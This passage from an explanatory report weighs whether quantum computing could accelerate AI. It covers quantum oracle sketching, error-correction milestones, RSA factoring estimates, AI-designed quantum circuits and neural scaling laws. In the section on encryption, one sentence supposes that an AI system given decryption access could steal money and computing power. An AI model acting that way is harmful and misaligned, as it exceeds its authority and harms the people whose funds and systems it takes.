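samples. For a million entries, 1,000 queries and an error of 10%, that is ten trillion. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of building queries from samples can avoid the factor Q², which arises because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes.

The method also works for lists of numbers and for matrices, so a quantum solver for linear equations can run on sketched data. Reading out every weight was the most resource-intensive step in the schemes for training neural networks. This method instead uses a small set of random measurements, called classical shadows, to build a compact classical model that predicts labels for new examples.

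### What the theorems prove

The main theorem about learning concerns a linear classifier. Each of N examples has D features, such as how often each word appears in a review, and a label of +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer can do this with a number of samples roughly proportional to N and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. An ordinary machine can't do it with that many samples if its memory grows no faster than D⁰·⁹⁹, or D to any other fixed power below 1. The quantum method requires sparse data and a moderate condition number. Similar theorems cover linear equations and dimension reduction, which describes each example by its position along the direction in which the data vary most.

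The limit on ordinary machines comes from counting what they can remember. Suppose a task requires Q_C pieces of information, and each piece is scattered across blocks of N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. M samples make up M/N blocks, so the machine collects at most about S × M/N pieces. If it sees as many samples as the quantum computer, about NQ², it needs a memory of at least roughly

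S ≥ Q_C / Q².

For a problem called Forrelation, which asks whether one function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N, and so does the memory an ordinary machine needs. Any task where Q_C grows even slightly faster than Q² gives this kind of memory saving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tasks that lost their exponential speedup to dequantization, such as recommending products, may still have an exponential advantage in memory.

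Unlike the quantum advantage in factoring, this one does not depend on an unproven assumption about how hard a problem is. It would hold even if the ordinary machine had unlimited computing time. But it is a worst-case result. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, which any general-purpose method has to be able to handle. An ordinary method might need little memory on a particular real dataset.

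### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for the memory saving in real data, mainly film reviews from IMDb and measurements of gene activity (RNA) in about 68,000 blood cells. The tasks were to separate positive reviews from negative ones, distinguish types of cell, and find the main direction of variation in each dataset. To fit the data into smaller ordinary machines, the team merged words or genes at random into fewer groups and recorded how performance fell. Ordinary streaming methods, which process samples one at a time, needed about ten thousand times as much memory to match the quantum method, and methods that store the data needed about a million times as much. The quantum method used fewer than 60 logical qubits.

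No quantum computer took part, and the team didn't simulate the circuits, because circuits of that size are beyond today's ordinary computers. Their theorems show that the quantum method converges to the exact solution, so they calculated that solution on an ordinary computer. They counted the qubits for the classifier with a formula:

qubits = 2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4

Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50,000 reviews containing 100,000 different words, the most common of which appears in 30,000 reviews, the formula gives 36 + 15 + 4 = 55 qubits. Doubling the vocabulary adds only two qubits.

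The comparison treats one qubit as one stored number. A million times 60 qubits is 60 million numbers, about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. The saving has no practical value on datasets of this size, so the case for the method depends on how it scales.

Zhao and colleagues claim an advantage on real data only in memory, because a simple estimate of the number of samples is impractically high. If the margin that decides a label is one part in 10,000, the quantum method might need about 100 million passes through the data, while ordinary streaming methods converged within tens of passes. For 50,000 reviews, that is five trillion samples. For each sample, the computer must single out one position among hundreds of thousands, which takes roughly 17 Toffoli gates. At the 170 microseconds per gate that Babbush and colleagues estimated, the run would take about 460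 years. The real figure could be much lower, since a classifier can be right even when the circuit is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues say that finding out would require simulating the full circuits.

### Saving memory and saving time

An ordinary program can add up a trillion numbers while storing only a running total, but it still has to read all of them. Quantum oracle sketching saves memory in this way on tasks where ordinary programs provably can't, but its running time still grows with the size of the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the data would take about as long, and might be faster in practice because its gates are faster. The quantum computer has a large time advantage only over ordinary machines that are short of memory. If the data keep changing while the rule behind them stays the same, those machines need vastly more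 samples than the quantum computer does.

Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made of all the atoms in the observable universe. It adds that this would also take a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe. In practice, loading speed limits the dataset to a much smaller size. A quantum computer that took in one sample every microsecond would load about 3 × 10¹³ samples a year. If each sample held 100 four-byte numbers, a year's data would total about 13 petabytes, which a data center can store.

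The saving matters more when data arrive too fast to store. The team's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which produces petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But the quantum computer just described would take in only 1.4 terabytes an hour, more than 700 times slower than the collider produces data. Zhao and colleagues note that most of the rotations can happen in any order, so running many of them in parallel might be much faster, though it would probably require more qubits.

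The sceptic Amit Hagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, also describes the result as memory compression, not a speedup, on a machine that doesn't exist yet. He objects that the team's extrapolation to hundreds of qubits ignores an "exponential runtime overhead". The current text of the paper describes an overhead roughly proportional to N, which is equivalent because N grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

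### From linear classifiers to large networks

Language models have many nonlinear layers, and the team writes that its results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for them. The method also doesn't reduce the arithmetic in training, so it adds nothing to effective compute. Memory limits AI too, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that large language models had grown 410-fold every two years while memory capacity doubled. But AI chips need that memory to hold weights that they read repeatedly, and Holevo's limit prevents a few hundred qubits from supplying them.

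Extending the advantage to large networks would require a quantum algorithm that trains many nonlinear layers from a stream of samples, with few enough queries to keep NQ² manageable. It would also require evidence that classical computers can't do the same on text or images with the memory they have. Even then, training would be faster only if the whole run, including loading the data, took less time than it does in a data center.

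Rewriting training as linear equations, as in the scheme by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), and then sketching the equations would take too long in the million-weight example. Loading just one entry for each of the 10²⁰ unknowns, at one per microsecond, would take about three million years.

Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the sketching paper, imagine a more modest use. A module with fewer than 300 logical qubits could sit next to a language model and record everything that passes through the model, though users could ask the module only certain questions, a limited number of times. They warn that slow data loading may remain a barrier to practical use.

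*Single-shot online sequence classification with unbounded quantum memory advantage* (2026) proves a separate quantum memory advantage for running a classifier that reads a sequence one item at a time. The gap between the amounts of quantum and ordinary memory needed can grow without limit. A matching advantage in training has been suggested but not proved.

Two studies from September 2026 tested the sketching method. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (Li, Nehru and colleagues, 2026) applied the qubit formula to three datasets of network traffic for recognizing attacks. The estimate was far below the memory needed to store the data, but not always below the memory needed by a simple streaming method, because removing rare features can leave so few that the streaming method needs very little. With 50,000 examples and 40 remaining features, for example, the paper's version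 of the formula gives up to 49 qubits, while the streaming method stores 40 numbers.

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, concludes that the method isn't practical on current machines. Most of them run circuits that users submit in advance, so new samples can't change a computation that is already running. He instead converted the samples into circuits on an ordinary computer beforehand, which gives up the proven memory advantage.

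Markidis then simulated the method on 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight mutated copies of each of four parents. The task was to find another sequence with the same parent. With one query and 8,192 samples, about half the number of four-letter stretches in the data, the method was right 99% of the time. This supports the hope that a task may need far fewer samples than an accurate oracle does. With the total number of samples fixed at 32,768, the error in the similarity scores rose from 0.1% with two queries to 0.4% with four and 1.5% with eight, which matches the factor Q².

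The main problem was the number of gates in the circuits. A smaller version with nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed about 400,000 two-qubit gates, even after Markidis merged repeated rotations of the same amplitude. On hardware that makes one error per 1,000 gates, a single run would contain about 400 errors.

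## Quantum hardware in late 2026 and how suddenly it could matter

Almost every quantum method that could help AI at scale needs a calculation far longer than present machines can finish. A machine needs enough logical qubits to hold the problem, with error rates low enough for them to last the whole calculation. It must also perform enough T gates, or the closely related Toffoli gates (one Toffoli takes about four T gates), and run fast enough that the answer is still useful when it arrives. A machine can hold the record on one of these four measures and be poor on the others.

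### Error rates

Adding physical qubits to a logical qubit helps only if the physical qubits are good enough, because every extra qubit is another part that can fail. Suppose each physical operation fails with probability p. Below a threshold p_th, a larger code corrects errors faster than it adds them:

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code distance, an odd number. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 simultaneous errors. Each step from one odd distance to the next divides the logical error rate by p_th / p, which is 2 if the physical error rate is half the threshold and 12 if it is a twelfth.

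The company Quantinuum reached about that factor in October 2026 on Helios, a machine whose 98 qubits are electrically charged barium atoms. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in 7, then 19, then 37 atoms and checked it for errors 20 times in a row. The error rate per round of checks fell from 550 per million to 38 and then to 5. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 per million for Willow, Google's superconducting chip.

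The figure of 5 per million is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be between 3 and 9. The largest version also needed 36 more atoms to do the checking, bringing the total to 73 of Helios's 98, so the machine has room for only one such logical qubit.

Storing information is the easiest task for a logical qubit. Operations between two logical qubits, which the team could test only up to distance 5, failed about 70 times per million. All of these were Clifford gates, which error-correcting codes handle with little overhead and ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. The experiment included no logical T gates. The team also worked out the corrections after the runs had ended, but a long calculation needs them while it runs. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) quotes Steven Flammia, a physicist at Virginia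 Tech who was not involved, who calls the result impressive but says it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations.

Helios is also slow. Lavasani and colleagues trained neural networks to work out the corrections in a few hundred microseconds per round, about ten times faster than Helios produces the data. This implies that each round on Helios takes a few milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on superconducting chips. At 3 milliseconds per round, a billion Toffoli gates would take 35 days even if each needed only one round. With the 165 rounds per gate that Babbush and colleagues estimated in 2020, they would take about 16 years, though newer ways of preparing the special states need fewer rounds.

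### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits with 468 T gates and called it "one of the world's largest-known error correction demonstrations". The experiment detected errors but did not correct them. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team starts with a circuit of Clifford gates, in which certain combinations of measurements have to agree if nothing goes wrong. A few extra qubits test those combinations, and the program discards every run that fails a test. The team then inserts T gates only where they don't disturb the tests.

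The current version of the experiment encodes 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones. The twelve extra qubits are enough to detect errors but too few to correct them, so the program kept only about one run in 2,600, which left 1,389 results after 14.5 minutes. The quantum state that produced these results had a fidelity (its overlap with the state of an error-free machine) of at least 0.349.

Discarding runs with detected errors works for small circuits, but the share of runs kept shrinks exponentially as circuits grow. At the same noise level, a circuit twice as large would leave about one run in seven million, and one ten times as large about one in 10³⁴. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

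The experiment's T gates were also unusually easy to perform. On IBM's chips, a T gate is a software adjustment to the control signals that follow, and it adds no noise. On fully error-corrected qubits, each T gate normally needs a specially purified state. The experiment's 468 T gates are therefore much less of an achievement than 468 on corrected qubits would be.

Ordinary computers have since reproduced the 70-qubit run. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the exact probability of each of its 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 Nvidia chips. Because the qubits formed an open chain and the circuit was only 70 layers deep, the team could work from one end of the chain to the other, which needs only 2³⁵ numbers at a time, compared with the 2⁷⁰ amplitudes needed to follow the qubits through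 time. The T gates made no difference to the amount of computation. IBM's researchers responded by joining the ends of the chain into a ring, with 64 qubits and 314 T gates, and Manabe and colleagues consider that version out of reach for their method.

Some reporting is out of date. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, still described the 70-qubit run on December 3 as one that no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time. Neither version has a practical use, because the task is to sample the output of a random circuit.

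### Targets for 2028 and 2029

The most concrete target is the US Department of Energy's Q Competition, which aims for 100 logical qubits running 100,000 hard operations by late 2028, according to a joint release from IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chipmaker AMD (IBM, 2026). The release puts IBM's progress at up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations, about 230 times fewer operations than the target. The real gap is larger, because the target calls for fault-tolerant machines and IBM's runs only detected errors. OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* points out that the release doesn't define a hard operation. The release also doesn't explain why the count is 438 when the July announcement had 468 T gates.

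The target is also less firm than it sounds. According to OKdiario, the department's page lists a minimum of 100 logical qubits but not the 100,000 operations. Quantum Computing Report described an earlier specification of 150 to 250 logical qubits and one error per 100 million operations. The prizes could reach $215 million, but only $2.5 million is in the 2026 budget, and Congress has to approve the rest.

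Quantinuum's results allow a rough estimate of the hardware needed to reach that error rate. If the factor of 12 held, three more steps in code distance would reduce 5 errors per million to about 3 per billion. Each logical qubit would then need 127 atoms, or about 250 including those used to check for errors. A hundred logical qubits would need between 12,700 and 25,000 atoms, at least 130 times as many as Helios has, not counting any used to prepare states for T gates.

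Quantinuum (2026) expects its fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029. In the same release, it warns investors that the October results may not carry over to larger scales or to logical computation, and that it may miss its dates. IBM plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing and to build its first large-scale machine by 2029, according to CNA's *IBM, AMD, Oak Ridge National Laboratory launch quantum error correction platform*. In November 2025, a Harvard-led team showed a system of 448 atoms that combined the main ingredients of error-corrected computing. The lead author, Dolev Bluvstein, said in Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) that the design was "conceptually scalable" but that many technical challenges remained in reaching millions of qubits.

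After the hardware results of 2025, Aaronson wrote that he takes the companies' roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously than before. In a comment on the same post, Craig Gidney, who works on quantum error correction at Google, put the chance at over 90% that some group will reach one error per trillion logical Clifford gates before 2030. That error rate would be tens of millions of times lower than that of the two-qubit logical gates on Helios.

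### How far this is from training a neural network

If the 2028 target is met, the number of operations will have grown from 438 to 100,000 in two years, or about 15-fold a year. That is far faster than IBM's schedule for its Nighthawk chip, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IBM Adds Nighthawk and Loon to Its Quantum Portfolio* gives as 5,000 two-qubit operations at launch, rising to about 15,000 by 2028. The table generously assumes that hard operations keep growing 15-fold a year after 2028. The training figures are the earlier estimates for 100 training steps at the size where the quantum method overtakes a single ordinary processor.

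| Calculation | Hard operations | Years after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department target | 100,000 | 0 |
| Simulating the molecule FeMoco | 340 million Toffoli gates | 3 |
| Breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption | 1 billion Toffoli gates | 3 |
| Training, better solver, readout free | 6 × 10¹¹ T gates | 6 |
| Training, better solver, with readout | 10²² T gates | 14 |
| Training, HHL with readout | 2 × 10²⁸ T gates | 20 |

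The last two rows are too optimistic even on this assumption. Lower error rates allow a longer calculation but don't make it any faster. A machine that performed one T gate every microsecond would perform about 3 × 10¹³ in a year, so 10²² would take it some 300 million years. Such a machine could do the calculation in the row with free readout, but this would require a readout method that nobody has, and at that size the quantum computer would beat only one slow processor, not a data center.

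So hardware that meets every published roadmap would still be useless for training, and a breakout by this route would need a much better algorithm. Algorithms can improve abruptly and by a large factor, as those for breaking encryption have.

### The falling cost of breaking encryption

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, typically 2,048 bits long. Shor's algorithm can factor such a number on a large enough quantum computer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the figure to under a million qubits, running for less than a week. Both estimates assume one error per 1,000 operations and a microsecond per round of error checks, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better design of the computation.

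*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources required by these and later designs, including Sharma and Lau's 2026 design.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 6,200 | 2.7 billion |
| Gidney (2025) | 1,435 | 6.4 billion |
| Sharma and Lau (2026) | 1,806 | 2.55 billion |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 2,433 | 0.98 billion |

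The table shows roughly where the saving from 2019 to 2025 came from. Better arithmetic cut the number of logical qubits by a factor of 4.3. Better error-correction schemes cut the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, counting the whole machine, from about 3,200 to under 700, a factor of about 4.6. In exchange, Gidney's 2025 design uses more than twice as many gates and takes longer to run.

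The better arithmetic represents a huge number by its remainders after division by many small primes. The number 23 leaves remainders 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and the number 4 leaves 1, 4 and 4. Multiplying each pair of remainders and taking remainders again gives 2, 2 and 1, which are the remainders of 92, or 23 × 4. A quantum computer can process one small prime at a time and reuse the same qubits, so it never has to hold the full 2,048-bit number. The drawback is that each of the roughly 20,000 primes needs its own pass.

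Li and colleagues, most of them at a Beijing company and Tsinghua University, cut the gate count with a search driven by a large language model. Gidney's circuit does a separate table lookup for each prime. The new circuit shares each lookup among as many as 24 primes, which takes more working space, so the search had to redesign the neighboring stages at the same time. Some of the savings come from registers so short that they overflow about once in ten billion times. Random testing would almost certainly miss errors that rare, so the team proved an upper limit on their probability.

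The estimated number of qubits a computation needs can fall overnight when someone publishes a better circuit. If the number of physical qubits in the best machines doubled every year, a twentyfold saving would be equal to a little over four years of building. But that saving came from several papers over about six years, and a lower estimate has no practical effect until a machine exists that can use it. Harvard's machine has 448 atoms, and a million is more than 2,000 times that number.

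### Why the first useful machine could arrive abruptly

Error correction makes it more likely that quantum computers will become useful suddenly. The logical error rate falls exponentially with the code distance, while the number of physical qubits grows only with its square. Moving from distance 7 to distance 13 in Quantinuum's code takes 3.4 times as many atoms per logical qubit. If each increase of two in distance cuts the error rate by a factor of 12, calculations can then run about 1,700 times longer. One new generation of hardware could therefore take quantum computers from demonstrations to real chemistry. Factoring also has a threshold, because a machine slightly too small to factor a 2,048-bit number can't break any keys of that size, while a slightly larger one can break them one after another.

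Secrecy could make the change look even more abrupt. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls kept their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb secret. Aaronson expects that researchers who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption will at some point do the same, and says this may already have happened. The paper by Li and colleagues shows that at least some groups were still publishing in November 2026. But the public estimates are best read as upper limits on the resources needed.

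A sudden breakthrough in code-breaking would be a security emergency, but not a step towards superintelligence. Shor's algorithm outputs a pair of factors, and whoever had them could read other people's messages and impersonate them. An AI system with such access could do more damage, or steal money and computing power, but it would not reason any better. The same machine wouldn't speed up neural network training, because training involves no hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find.

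### AI that designs quantum computers

At present, neural networks contribute much more to quantum computing than the reverse. In October 2026 researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum computing company QuEra asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic language model, to design quantum circuits for eight common building blocks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, the researchers described each circuit to the model in plain language. The model wrote its designs as Python programs, and an evaluator checked each one and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. The model then tried again, with no human input between rounds.

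On seven of the eight tasks, the model found designs that use both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones. A combined measure of qubits and gates fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by more than 9,100 for a decoder in an optimization algorithm, where the number of qubits dropped from about 190,000 to 2,395. The hardest test was modular inversion, which accounts for most of the computation in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve encryption. After 53 hours, the model found a way to recover information from the numbers themselves instead of storing it. One of the resulting designs uses 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier one but 17 times fewer gates.

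The team hasn't run any of the circuits on a quantum computer. The evaluator tested them on samples of inputs, which gives good evidence that they work but doesn't guarantee that they work on every input. The model's output tended to express doubt about its own improvements and return to familiar approaches, so the researchers had it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to consider a wider range of ideas.

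The gains depend heavily on how much a circuit had already been studied. The gain of 9,100 times was on a little-studied decoder. On factoring, which specialists have been refining for decades, the search by Li and colleagues cut the gate count by a factor of about 4.7 relative to Gidney's design at the same precision. Chemistry lies in between. FeMoco is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms in the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Over eight years of work by many groups, its estimate fell from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 to 340 million, a factor of 147,000, or about 4.4 a year.

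If AI systems can now produce such reductions in days, useful quantum computing could arrive earlier than the hardware roadmaps suggest. The training estimate would also fall, but probably not far enough. A factor of 9,100 would bring 2 × 10²⁸ T gates down to about 2 × 10²⁴. Smaller circuits would not reduce the number of runs needed for readout.

AI also helps run quantum computers. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) reports that the physicist Mikhail Lukin and colleagues built a neural network that identifies errors during a calculation. It cut error rates by up to 17 times compared with existing programs and ran thousands of times faster. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a control program that restored a laser system at QuEra after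 hundreds of simulated and real disturbances.

AI already helps improve quantum computers, but no one has demonstrated that quantum computers improve AI. A feedback loop that could lead to a breakout would need both. AI could improve itself much more directly by designing better ordinary chips or training methods.

### Materials and data from quantum simulation

If quantum computers contribute to AI within the next decade, they will most likely do so through simulation. The U.S. Department of Energy wants the machines for this purpose, and its announcement names chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics as the targets. The first steps have begun on today's hardware. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports that IBM and Oak Ridge simulated magnetic materials with quantum computers and the Frontier supercomputer.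 FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD* describes what the partners and the Cleveland Clinic call the first computations of fusion materials on a quantum computer.

A quantum simulation could point to a material for better chips, but making the material, turning it into a working transistor or memory cell, and building factories would take much longer than the simulation. Even a tenfold gain in chip performance per dollar is worth only about a year of AI progress. The gain would reach data centers over several years as operators replaced their chips, so AI progress would speed up a little instead of jumping.

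Quantum computers could affect AI sooner by producing training data, the use that Tomašev and colleagues expect first, because a model can learn from new data as soon as it exists. However, there would be little of this data. At 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, a calculation the size of FeMoco's would take about 16 hours, so one machine would finish some 550 a year. Those results could serve as reference points for correcting faster, less accurate methods, and a model trained that way might predict the properties of molecules far better than today's models do. Simpler simulations would yield more data. It is hard to see how this data would make an AI better at writing code, planning or reasoning about subjects outside physics and chemistry, and superintelligence requires broad ability.

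### Forecasts

Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicted in August that no large-scale AI work in companies will run on quantum hardware by 2028. It expects fault-tolerant quantum computing for AI to remain in research and development through 2030, with too few logical qubits for economically viable algorithms. Gartner also says that vendors who advertise "quantum AI" usually mean something else, such as ordinary programs that borrow ideas from quantum mechanics, or experiments that attach a small quantum circuit to an ordinary model. The forecast is meant for companies planning their budgets, so it provides little evidence about whether a research breakthrough will happen. But large-scale company use is a low bar, and nothing in the published roadmaps contradicts Gartner's prediction that quantum AI will fail to meet it.

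Hardware optimists mostly don't dispute this. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in Quantinuum's study, said in the company's release that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful computing with fewer than a million physical qubits. Lukin hopes to lay the scientific foundations for useful machines and to use AI to speed up the work. Neither comment is about AI capability. Aaronson, who is confident that quantum computing works, harshly criticizes companies that tell investors it will revolutionize machine learning, and sees almost no overlap between them and the companies making real technical progress.

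Spiropulu and Neven are the exception in expecting quantum computing to transform AI. In the summary of their essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, they describe quantum AI as "unconstrained by the limitations of classical computation". The known speedups for learning from ordinary data don't support such a strong claim. Their forecast that quantum computing and AI will merge by 2056 is compatible with Gartner's forecast, which stops at 2030, and leaves another 26 years for someone to find the missing algorithm.

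## How much computing power and new methods each add to neural networks

Neural networks improve because developers train them with more computing power, and because better methods and data get more out of that power. They could cause a breakout only if computing power or the gains from better methods and data rose far above trend.

### What ten times more computing power buys

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, called a token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text, and a formula that describes this pattern is called a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to more than 400 models:

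L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few weights and too little text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and the loss for a given budget is lowest when N and D grow in equal proportion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and published better constants:

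L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The two penalties come to 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of 1.974. With ten times as much computing power, the weights and the tokens would each grow by √10, or about 3.2 times. The penalties would shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss would fall to 1.921. That removes a third of the loss above the floor, but less than 3% of the total loss. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%.

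Small differences in loss can matter a lot, though. An earlier model, Gopher, used about as much computing power as Chinchilla but divided it badly, with four times as many weights and less than a quarter as many tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.000, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on a broad test of knowledge. By the formula, dividing the computing power correctly lowered the loss as much as using 2.3 times more of it would have.

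Scaling laws make large training runs fairly predictable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power. A bigger run on the same curve is therefore unlikely to cause a breakout, although particular abilities might still jump while the loss falls smoothly.

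The curves can mislead when researchers extrapolate from runs that are too small. An influential 2020 scaling law, based mostly on small models, recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger models instead of more training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites its conflict with later results as a case where small runs were a poor guide. The formula is also only a convenient fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data with a more flexible method, which predicted new points with about half the error. On that fit, ten times more computing power removes 31% of the loss above the floor instead of 34%, so the worked example barely changes.

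### Spending, chips and better methods

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute for the largest language models comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. At those rates, a developer that spends $100 million on its largest run this year would spend $350 million next year and get 5.2 times as much computation. If better algorithms and data also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a tenth, which is Epoch AI's best guess, next year's run would match one that used 52 times as much computation with this year's methods.

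Because the factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. On these figures, better methods supply 58% of the growth in effective compute, spending 32% and chips 10%. But the range for methods is 2x to 50x, so these shares could change a lot.

| Improvement in methods per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from methods | Years skipped by a 10x gain | By a 100x gain |
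|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 30% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10x | 52x | 58% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50x | 260x | 70% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Computing power is more likely to fall below its trend than to leap above it. Epoch AI attributed an earlier growth rate of 4.2x a year to faster chips (about 1.4x), more chips (1.7x) and longer training runs (1.5x). Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate, because a three-month run would take 16 months after four years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, their share of new chips will have to double every year.

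Developers are still spending heavily to stay on trend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the fivefold growth continued until 2030, the largest models could train with roughly 3,000 times more computing power than today's.

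### Measuring algorithmic progress

Developers can easily count the computing power they use, but nobody can observe the quality of methods directly. Researchers usually pick a level of performance and measure how much the computation needed to reach it falls over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, the breakthrough image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

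Estimates for language models are higher and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared newer models with older ones they matched and found cuts of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but describes its method as unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reaches its estimate of 60x by averaging the trends at many levels of performance.

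The estimates vary partly because few models have published training figures, and comparing just two models can produce an absurd rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that some developers need up to 61x as much computation as others for the same ability. In its data, which exclude reasoning models, the improvements that all developers shared added only 7.5x while computing power grew almost 5,000x.

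Catching up is also much easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so a rate of 60x a year for catching up is weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

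Other studies track the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test score falls 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the decline varies by test from 9x to 900x a year, partly because developers can use extra computation in training to make a model cheaper to run.

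In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates why nanochat, a small program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge, is so much cheaper to train. Training nanochat costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips and 8 from better training text. He thinks that, apart from the switch to the transformer, better learning algorithms have probably added less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year.

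Byrnes also suspects that some developers count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. When its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5x improvement in its methods, but an outsider has already counted those chips in full as growth in computing power.

### The transformer

Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and takes a weighted average of their contents. It doesn't need the summary, and chips can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

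*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares how much computation small models of both kinds needed in training to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less at one loss and 29 times less at a lower loss. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a gap of about 77 times.

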